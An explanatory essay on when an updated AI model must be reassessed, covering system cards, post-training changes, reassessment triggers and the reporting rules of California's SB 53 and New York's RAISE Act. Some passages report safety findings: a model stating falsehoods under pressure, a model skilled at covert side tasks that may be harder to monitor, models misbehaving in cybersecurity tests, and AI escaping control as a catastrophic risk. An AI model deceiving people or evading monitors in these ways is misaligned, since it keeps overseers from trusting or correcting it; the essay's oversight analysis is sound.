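# When a changed AI model must be reassessed: legal triggers and developers' own thresholds

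## Why a changed model raises the question of reassessment

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and publish the results in a document called a system card. They then keep changing the models. A model released in September may have more training, new tools and fewer filters by November, sometimes under the same name, so the September test results may no longer hold. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to act when a model changes enough, and the largest developers have written their own rules. The rules differ on how much change is enough, what the developer must then do, and who decides.

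A reassessment trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to assess a model's risks again or to publish an updated account of them. Materiality is whether a change is large enough to matter under a given rule.

The question of reassessment comes up every few weeks. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an October 7 update to two cheaper models, which kept their names. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another Luna update dated October 29, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

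### How a released model changes

The core of a large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets these weights in stages. In the first and longest, pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a huge body of documents. Post-training is everything after that: fine-tuning on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Post-training changes both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with teaching its models to reason before they answer. A developer can resume post-training at any time after release, which produces a new set of weights even if the model's name stays the same.

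Other changes don't alter the model's weights. The most obvious is a new tool, such as a web browser or a way to run code, which lets a model take actions when before it could only write. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that it had built on the existing model.

A developer can also use more computing power for inference, the running of a finished model. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying weights as GPT-5.5, as the news site NeuronFeed reported, but applies extra computing in parallel to each request. OpenAI applied most of the GPT-5.5 test results to the Pro version. According to 4o4-ai, a site that reviewed the card, the company tested Pro separately only where the parallel setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards those risks called for. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether a change was material even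 though it involved no new training.

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because training teaches it to refuse some requests. Others are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a developer can tighten or loosen them in an afternoon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organisations it has vetted.

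The last item is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer exchanges. Deleting those few paragraphs could presumably undo the improvement.

### Safety assessments and system cards

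A safety assessment of a leading model starts with specific catastrophes, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with the model's help. The developer sets the threshold of ability at which such harm becomes plausible, tests whether the model reaches it, chooses safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence includes scores from automated tests, attempts by expert "red teams" to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without it.

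The assessment produces an argument with premises about capabilities, propensities (how the model tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools, access and computing resources let it do). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the AI-testing organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, lists tool use, parallel computing, the number of users and a lack of oversight as affordances. A change can invalidate one premise without affecting the others. When Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the general public, it kept its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low", but noted that general availability had created new pathways to harm. Those pathways came from access, so tests of the model's abilities would not have shown them.

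System cards report all this for each release. Anthropic also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and each system card then describes how the new model changes the latest report's conclusions. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of July 15, so the card for a later model in effect amends it. OpenAI amends the system cards themselves. The Astra card's change log for its first month lists reworded sections, corrected scores on a health test that the company had misconfigured, and two new appendices.

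Developers routinely reuse conclusions from earlier assessments. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, described the company's safety measures as largely the same as those in the two previous cards. Reusing conclusions is sensible when little has changed, since a full assessment takes weeks of expert labour, but someone has to check first that little has changed.

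Even within a single release, the tested version of a model can differ from the released one. For its biology red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mostly used an earlier snapshot with refusals removed, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. Anthropic judged the snapshot representative, but suspected that some of the weaknesses its experts found were worse in the snapshot than in the released model, so it modestly lowered its confidence.

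### A point release in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. It is a fair example of how a "point release" (a new number after the decimal point) affects a model's safety profile. The new model beat its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most capability tests, but its gains in biology were modest. Experts who had worked with both models rated it equal to or below Mythos 5 in biology, and Anthropic kept the same risk designation and safeguards.

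The new model behaved better in some respects and worse in others. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It was less honest under pressure, going along more readily with instructions to state falsehoods that it judged mostly harmless. On overall misaligned behaviour, it improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. It was also among the most capable models the company had tested at carrying out covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

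That list is hard to reduce to a single "size of change". A rule based on biological capability would give almost no reason to reassess, while one based on honesty or covert ability would give some. For misalignment, whether there is reason to reassess depends on which model the changed one is compared with.

Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because of recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The August risk report had already taken these disclosures into account, and the change had little to do with the new weights. A safety argument can therefore weaken as people learn more, even if the model it describes stays the same.

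### Four questions to ask of any rule

Rules on changed models become comparable once they have answered the same four questions:

1. What change counts?
2. What duty follows: to publish something, to update existing documents, or to test again?
3. Who decides that a change counts?
4. Who can overrule that decision?

The second question matters because a developer can carry out one of the three duties without the others. When OpenAI corrected its health scores, it updated a document about a model that had not changed. A developer could also rely mostly on old tests in a new report on a changed model, though whether this is allowed depends on the rule.

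The third and fourth questions are about power, because a strict-sounding threshold barely constrains a developer if the developer alone judges whether a model has met it and nobody may challenge that judgment. In California, for example, a large developer publishes its own account of when a model counts as "substantially modified".

METR's template shows how the four answers fit together. The hypothetical developer runs lighter, perhaps automated, tests at set points, including after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment before putting the model on the market and whenever there is a "material" change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances. The developer decides what is material. The template's timing provisions don't let an outsider reject that decision, so any power to do so would have to come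 from a law.

The two levels of testing address a circular problem. A developer needs to know how much a model has changed before deciding how thoroughly to test it, but can find out only by testing. Anthropic faces the same problem when it reserves the right to skip its most laborious work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier. Quick tests at every change can provide a first estimate, as long as they measure what changed.

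### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. METR's template instead uses computing to trigger tests, at each doubling of "effective compute", a measure that adjusts raw computing power for improvements in training methods. Training operations are easy to count and hard to dispute, but the count does not change when a developer adds a tool, rewrites the system prompt or loosens a filter.

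A time interval avoids that problem because it applies no matter what the developer changes. METR's template calls for a full assessment of the most capable models on the market at least every six months. It allows exceptions if the model and its affordances have not changed since the last report to the EU's regulator, if a more capable model will arrive within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. But a fixed interval can be too slow. When updates arrive every few weeks, several generations of a model can be released and replaced within six months.

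Other triggers depend on a measured gain in capability, such as a rise of 10 points on a test of hacking skill. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already exceeded the best human scores on many of them. A trigger tied to such a test would not require reassessment, however much the model improved.

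Version numbers are a poor substitute for measuring what a model can do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day but rated only Astra "High" for the ability to improve AI systems, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described a point release of the company's mid-priced model that came close to the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work.

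The broadest trigger is a judgment that the safety argument has weakened. Under METR's template, a material change in the assumptions behind the decision to accept a risk triggers reassessment, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models works similarly. This trigger can cover every change described above, including new evidence about an unchanged model. It is also the easiest to argue one's way out of, so who makes the judgment matters far more than it does for a trigger based on a count of operations.

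### How small updates add up

Any trigger that depends on the size of a change needs a starting point to measure from. Suppose a developer must reassess a model whenever its score on a test of some dangerous ability has risen by 10 points or more. The model scored 50 at its last full assessment, and each of the next five updates adds 4 points.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last assessed version |
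|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 (reassess) |
| 4 | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 | 8 |

If the developer compares each version with the one before it, the gain is always 4 points, which never triggers a reassessment. The model ends up 20 points above any version the developer has assessed, twice the 10-point trigger. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the third update triggers a reassessment, and the count starts again from 62. More generally, if the trigger is T points and each update adds g points, where g is smaller than T, the first method never leads to a reassessment and the second leads to one every T/g updates, rounded up. Here 10/4 is 2.5, so the developer reassesses the model at every third update.

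The second method also has a loophole, because it depends on what counts as "assessed". A developer that runs a short battery of tests on every update, and counts that as an assessment, moves the starting point forward each time. The rightmost column then shows the same values as the one beside it. A rule intended to catch cumulative change has to state which assessments reset the starting point, and a light automated check should not be one of them.

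A developer may also compare a new model with one other than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is a reasonable shortcut for judging capability, and it means that even a large improvement over Opus 4.8 need not trigger a reassessment. The comparison is less convincing for propensities, since two equally capable models can behave quite differently, and Anthropic did examine the alignment of Opus 5 separately.

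The choice of which earlier model to compare against matters more when scores are noisy. On Anthropic's index combining many benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 159.46 and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, but the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 alone ran from about 158 to 169. A typical point release is hard to tell apart from no change when it is compared with its immediate predecessor. If the developer keeps comparing new releases with the same older model, the combined gains from several releases would stand out.

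Comparing new scores with old ones takes some care. Anthropic recalculates its index whenever it adds models, so old and new figures do not match exactly. OpenAI warns that the scores it shows for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. A table of these scores may therefore show a more recent version of an earlier model than the one OpenAI first assessed.

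Some people who read these documents closely worry about gradual change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade on November 9, ten weeks after the last. Two days later, the blogger Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) called the upgrade's biology results a modest improvement all round and added: "The frog continues to boil." Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, and thought this upgrade was unlikely to have made the decisive difference. But Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have counted as crossing the threshold, and doubted that the company's method would catch the decisive step in advance.

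## California: the developer states when a model is substantially modified

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer that releases a "substantially modified" version of a leading AI model to publish a report on it. The Act does not define the phrase but requires the largest developers to publish their own account of when a model meets it, and they can be fined if they depart from that account. A substantial modification triggers only the duty to publish, so any duty to test the model again comes from the developer's own promises.

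The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### The clauses on modified models

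Section 22757.12(c) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most of this stays the same from one version to the next, and none of it describes the model's dangers.

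A large frontier developer must add to the report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its own safety rules. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A system card with all the required information counts as the report.

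Section 22757.12(a) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The sixth of its ten required topics includes how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also produce the basic report when they substantially modify a model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn how they decide which changes are substantial.

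The Act is also unclear about which kinds of change count. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate output. This definition covers more than the model's weights, which are defined separately, so one could argue that a new tool or a rewritten system prompt modifies the model. But "version of an existing frontier model" more naturally suggests new weights. A large developer can resolve the ambiguity for its own models in its published test.

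### Whether the Act requires a new assessment

The reporting clause requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework. Read literally, the clause does not require the developer to test anything. A developer whose framework requires full tests of every modified version must summarise those tests, but one whose framework allows it to rely on tests of an earlier version can summarise the old tests.

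Other clauses come closer to requiring tests. The framework must describe how the developer assesses models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the developer must follow what it described. But the Act sets no minimum for how thorough or recent the tests must be. A developer that promises only to review its earlier results before each release can keep that promise without running new tests.

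An earlier draft came closer to linking modification with testing. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised a version in which developers had to explain when a model had changed enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The final Act mentions only disclosures. The July wording would not have required tests either, but it would have made developers state publicly when they would test again. It also let developers reuse an answer from a previous report if the reasoning had not materially changed. The final Act neither permits nor forbids this.

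The July committee analysis also recorded an amendment that would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain of the developer's own capability thresholds. That trigger would have depended on the model's measured ability, regardless of how large the developer considered the modification. The final Act does not include this requirement.

The Act indirectly limits the reuse of old tests by prohibiting materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented last year's results as if they came from the new version could break the law. Stating which version the developer tested would be much safer.

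### Deployment, internal use and changes to the framework

"Deploying" a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers restricted releases as well as public ones. Anthropic's vetted Mythos customers are third parties, so a substantially modified Mythos that exceeds the computing threshold needs a published report even though most of the public cannot use it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

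A separate rule covers a developer's own use of a model. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This covers whatever assessments the developer has made and does not require new ones. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The July draft would have made developers publish these assessments.

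The rule for internal models sets a fixed reporting schedule, which is a weakness because a developer could upgrade its internal model five times in a quarter and owe only one summary at the end. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the opposite complaint, that companies must file every quarter "even when nothing has changed", and warns that the filings could become a formality.

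A third provision requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Because the framework contains the developer's test for whether a model has been substantially modified, a developer that loosens the test must publicly justify the change, but it does not need anyone's approval.

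The 30-day publication deadline also leaves unclear which test applies between a change to the framework and its publication. Suppose a developer loosens its test on March 1, releases an update on March 10 that would have needed a report under the old test but not the new one, and publishes the revised framework on March 31. On a literal reading, the developer has met the deadline. The Attorney General could reply that the old framework was still the published one on March 10, so the developer had to comply with it.

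### Counting to 10^26

These duties apply only to frontier models. The count of operations toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The table gives invented examples in units of 10^25 operations, so the threshold appears as 10.

| Before the update | Update adds | Total | Is a report due? |
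|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | No: below the threshold |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | No: below the threshold |
| 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 | Yes: a new frontier model |
| 30 | 1 | 31 | Only if "substantially modified" |

The last three updates are the same size but have different legal results. The model that goes from 9.5 to 10.5 was not a frontier model before, so the developer has not modified an "existing frontier model". The updated model is presumably a new frontier model, and the developer must report on it however little the update changed. The model that starts at 30 was already covered, so whether the developer must report depends on the undefined phrase "substantially modified". In the top row, the developer does not have to report, even though it has doubled the model's training and may have changed its behaviour a great deal.

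The count captures gradual change only once, when the total passes 10. A model at 9 that gains 0.4 with each update reaches 9.4, then 9.8, then 10.2, so the third update makes it a frontier model. Splitting the work into smaller updates does not avoid this, because the total never resets. After that, the count cannot show whether further updates add up to a substantial modification. That depends on which earlier version the developer compares them with, and the Act leaves that choice to the developer's test.

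### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below the threshold

The threshold excludes some very capable models, as became clear in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the statement that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Counting later training, as SB 53 requires, therefore does not bring these models above the threshold.

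SB 53's reporting clause applies only to frontier models, so it does not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could completely retrain such a model without having to file a report under SB 53, as long as the total compute stayed below that threshold. This is true even though Anthropic presumably remains a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough to keep that status.

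Outsiders mostly have to guess which models are covered, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. A commenter on backslashN's post thought that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, were above the threshold, and that several earlier Opus models, possibly including Opus 5, were below it. When an update appears without a report, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developer judged the change too small or the model was never covered.

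Anthropic reports on models that may be below the threshold of 10^26 operations. For example, it published a full system card for Opus 5, and it told California legislators in 2025 that it already released such cards. But SB 53 does not require cards for models below the threshold, so Anthropic could shorten them or stop publishing them without breaching the reporting clause. The ban on misleading statements may add little for these models, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and the Act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

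Anthropic now considers the threshold too high. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU uses as its default. Every model in the table above except the one that starts at 4 is already over the current threshold or within a factor of two of it, and all of them would be far above the lower one. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

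The law's scope had already drawn criticism. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a mistake.

Replacing computing power with another single number might not help with modified models. Kaplan discusses how laboratories could pace their progress using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A reassessment trigger based on it would therefore miss any update made entirely through post-training.

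By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Act does not require it to review the term "substantially modified". The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only advise, so any change needs a new law.

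### What the Attorney General can challenge

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. For each violation, the court sets a penalty of up to $1 million based on severity. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that modifies its model and publishes nothing has broken the Act but faces no penalty under this clause. The Act preserves any remedies under other laws.

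The Attorney General's simplest case over a modified model would be that the developer breached its own framework. The state would show what the published test says, that the update met it, and that the developer published no report. Nobody would need to decide what "substantially modified" means. This gives developers a reason to keep their tests vague, because a breach is much easier to prove when a company has promised a report whenever a score rises by 10 points than when it has promised to consider all relevant factors.

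The case is harder when a large developer releases an update without a report and the update does not count as a substantial modification under the developer's published test. Whether the Attorney General could still win depends on who gets to interpret "substantially modified." The developer would argue that its test is decisive, because the Act requires it to explain how it "determines" when a report is due and it followed its explanation. The Attorney General would argue that the phrase has its own legal meaning, and that the published test is only the developer's opinion of that meaning.

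The Attorney General has good arguments from the text. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty and publish no test, so "substantially modified" must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one. The reporting clause does not add "as determined by the developer", and the Act requires courts to construe it liberally to further its purposes. A court might still hesitate to fine a company for following a test that had been on its website for a year. If courts accepted the Attorney General's view, a developer's test could add to its legal duties but not reduce them.

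The Attorney General can also challenge a materially false or misleading statement, such as a claim that an update left a model's dangerous capabilities unchanged when the developer's own tests showed otherwise. A developer has a defence if it shows both that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The defence applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly but wrongly decided it owed no report could not rely on it, though its honesty might reduce the penalty. Industry groups asked unsuccessfully for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

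Before any of this, the Attorney General has to learn of a possible violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the best of these sources for decisions about modified models. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General, and those employees are likely to know how large an update was. It does not protect contractors, such as an outside red-teamer who thinks a developer has understated a change.

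No public case seems to have tested these questions by early December 2026. The Act gives no agency the power to define "substantially modified" by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services may write rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces at the start of implementation. Until the state makes that choice, it is hard to say whether a one-sentence test for modified models would satisfy the law.

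### Two definitions California could have used

An earlier California law, AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data whenever they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. It defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning.

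That definition would catch most point releases. Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on most capability tests, so its performance had changed, and adding a web browser would change a system's functionality. "Materially" is still vague, but the definition specifies what developers should look at, and they could not consider only the dangerous capabilities. In court, the Attorney General could argue that the legislature had used nearly the same words a year earlier and meant the same thing. The developer could answer that the legislature knew how to define the term and chose not to. The two duties also differ in the work they require, since updating a notice about training data takes much less than summarising risk assessments.

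Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set numerical thresholds. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The update in the bottom row of the table, at 10^25 operations, would have been too small to create a new covered model.

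The numerical thresholds in SB 1047 also helped determine who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's model. SB 53 is less clear about this. Its compute count includes only modifications that "the developer applies", but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted the bill to state explicitly that a developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified.

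A numerical test is much easier to enforce than an undefined phrase, but a fixed number would have become outdated. IT之家 reported that McCandlish believes much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, not only from more computing power. If so, an update using well under 3 × 10^25 operations could now change a model more than a larger update would have in 2024.

SB 1047 would also have placed heavier duties on developers of the models it covered. They would have had to assess before deployment whether a model could cause critical harm, and to hire an outside auditor, according to the September analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The penalty for a first offence that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. For a repeat offence, it could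 have reached 30%.

### Why the legislature left the test to developers

The September analysis gives no specific reason for letting developers write the test, but the bill's history suggests one. In the veto message, Newsom objected to rules based on a model's size and cost, and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Newsom then convened a group of experts, who warned in a June 2025 report against relying on a single threshold and urged lawmakers to keep both the metrics and the threshold values open to change. The group thought training compute might work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve closer attention. SB 53 uses compute in roughly that way, and leaves the question of how much a model has changed to the developer.

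The experts' slogan was "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener adopted their approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his July 2025 press release on the expanded bill. In its letter of support, Anthropic welcomed "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. According to the committee, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. Because the legislature was unwilling to prescribe how to test a model, it was also unlikely to define when a model had changed enough to need another report.

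Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. That fairly describes the September amendments, but it does not explain the missing definition, because the July draft had already left the test to developers. The amendments mainly removed ways to check on developers. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

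### The argument over delegation

The best argument for letting developers write the test is that they see every change to a model's training, tools and filters, while legislators see none. A definition written into law also goes out of date quickly, as the 10^26 threshold did within a year of taking effect. Even a weak published test is useful, because outsiders can compare it with other companies' tests and complain when a developer ignores it. Legal commentary at the time made a similar case for the Act as a whole. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability, and Lawfare noted that it formalised what a few developers already did.

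One objection is that the developer that would have to write the report also decides whether it is required, often just before a launch. A developer can choose a lenient or vague test, and can change it later if it publishes a justification. The tests will also differ between companies, even though the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the Act's findings because voluntary reports were inconsistent. If two developers make similar updates and only one publishes a report, readers may wrongly conclude that the other's model hardly changed.

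Other critics worry that the Act would burden developers too heavily, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A broad definition of modification would add to that burden. Developers release updates every few weeks, so they could spend much of their time reporting changes that make no difference to catastrophic risk. That is a good reason to let them exclude trivial updates, especially since a system card already satisfies the Act.

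Developers' expertise supports letting them draft the test, but it does not show that they should also make the final decision on whether the test is good enough. California could have kept the developer's test and let an agency reject one that was too vague, or set a minimum, such as requiring a report whenever a model crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53 as one in which government bodies verify companies' claims. Their co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. For modified models, the Act relies on the developer's test, and verification depends on an Attorney General who hears about a problem and is willing to sue over a phrase that no one has defined. New York copied the phrase but added a regulator.

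## New York and Illinois: a regulator and outside auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model. Neither law defines the phrase, but both require large developers to publish their own test for what qualifies. Illinois adopted a law with the same trigger in July 2026. The three laws differ mainly in who can check the developer's decision.

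| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" its test | "in detail" how it "handles" its test | how it "approaches" its test |
| Agency with a general power to make rules | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| AI-specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
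| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### New York's first version

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the original Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes came in a "chapter amendment", S8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The amendment repealed the December text and replaced it with one taken mostly from California's law.

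The December text did not require a report on a modified model. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, notes that the text had no equivalent of the transparency report. Developers instead had to write a safety and security protocol that included their testing procedures. They had to review it every year, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

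The original Act also barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This ban presumably covered updated models, so developers would have had to consider the risk of every release, however small the update. The amendment removed the ban, which was the closest New York came to requiring developers to reassess each version.

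The amendment also narrowed the set of derived models the Act covers. Under the December text, a model distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) could itself be a frontier model. Now only the amount of computing used determines whether a model is a frontier model, so a small distilled model can fall outside the Act even if it has much of the larger model's ability.

### Does "in detail" let the state reject a vague test?

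The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's reporting duty in section 1421(3). Section 1421(1)(f) copies the requirement that a large developer's framework cover how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". New York's sentence introducing the list of topics requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them, whereas California's wording is how the developer "approaches" them.

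Lawyers have mostly treated the two as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws "identical", and Cooley says New York copied its framework requirements. But New York added "in detail" to text it otherwise copied closely, and a court may well assume that the legislature meant something by the addition. The Act's findings support that reading, since they state that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient".

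Suppose a framework says only that the company considers all relevant factors when it decides whether a model is substantially modified. A test this vague makes it harder to prove that the company broke its own rule. In California, it arguably still counts as describing an approach. In New York, the Attorney General could argue that it is not a detailed description, so the company has failed to publish the "compliant document" that the Act requires. That failure carries a penalty even if the company never releases an update.

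But "in detail" applies to the description, and a developer can describe a very lenient test in detail. For example, it could explain that a committee of three executives compares each release with the previous one on six benchmarks, and that a report is due only if every score has doubled. Almost no update would meet that test. To challenge it, the Attorney General would have to argue, as in California, that "substantially modified" has its own legal meaning. Still, even a developer that relies on judgment would have to say something about who decides, what evidence they see and which earlier version they compare against.

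A developer may redact parts of its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It might want to hide, for example, the hacking score that triggers a report. The developer must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Act does not expressly entitle the state to see it.

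### The office and its power to make rules

The amended Act creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within New York's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay the office's costs. In September 2026, DIGIT made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

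Section 1429 gives the office its rulemaking power in two sentences. The first authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The second lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. Its examples include sending frameworks to the office.

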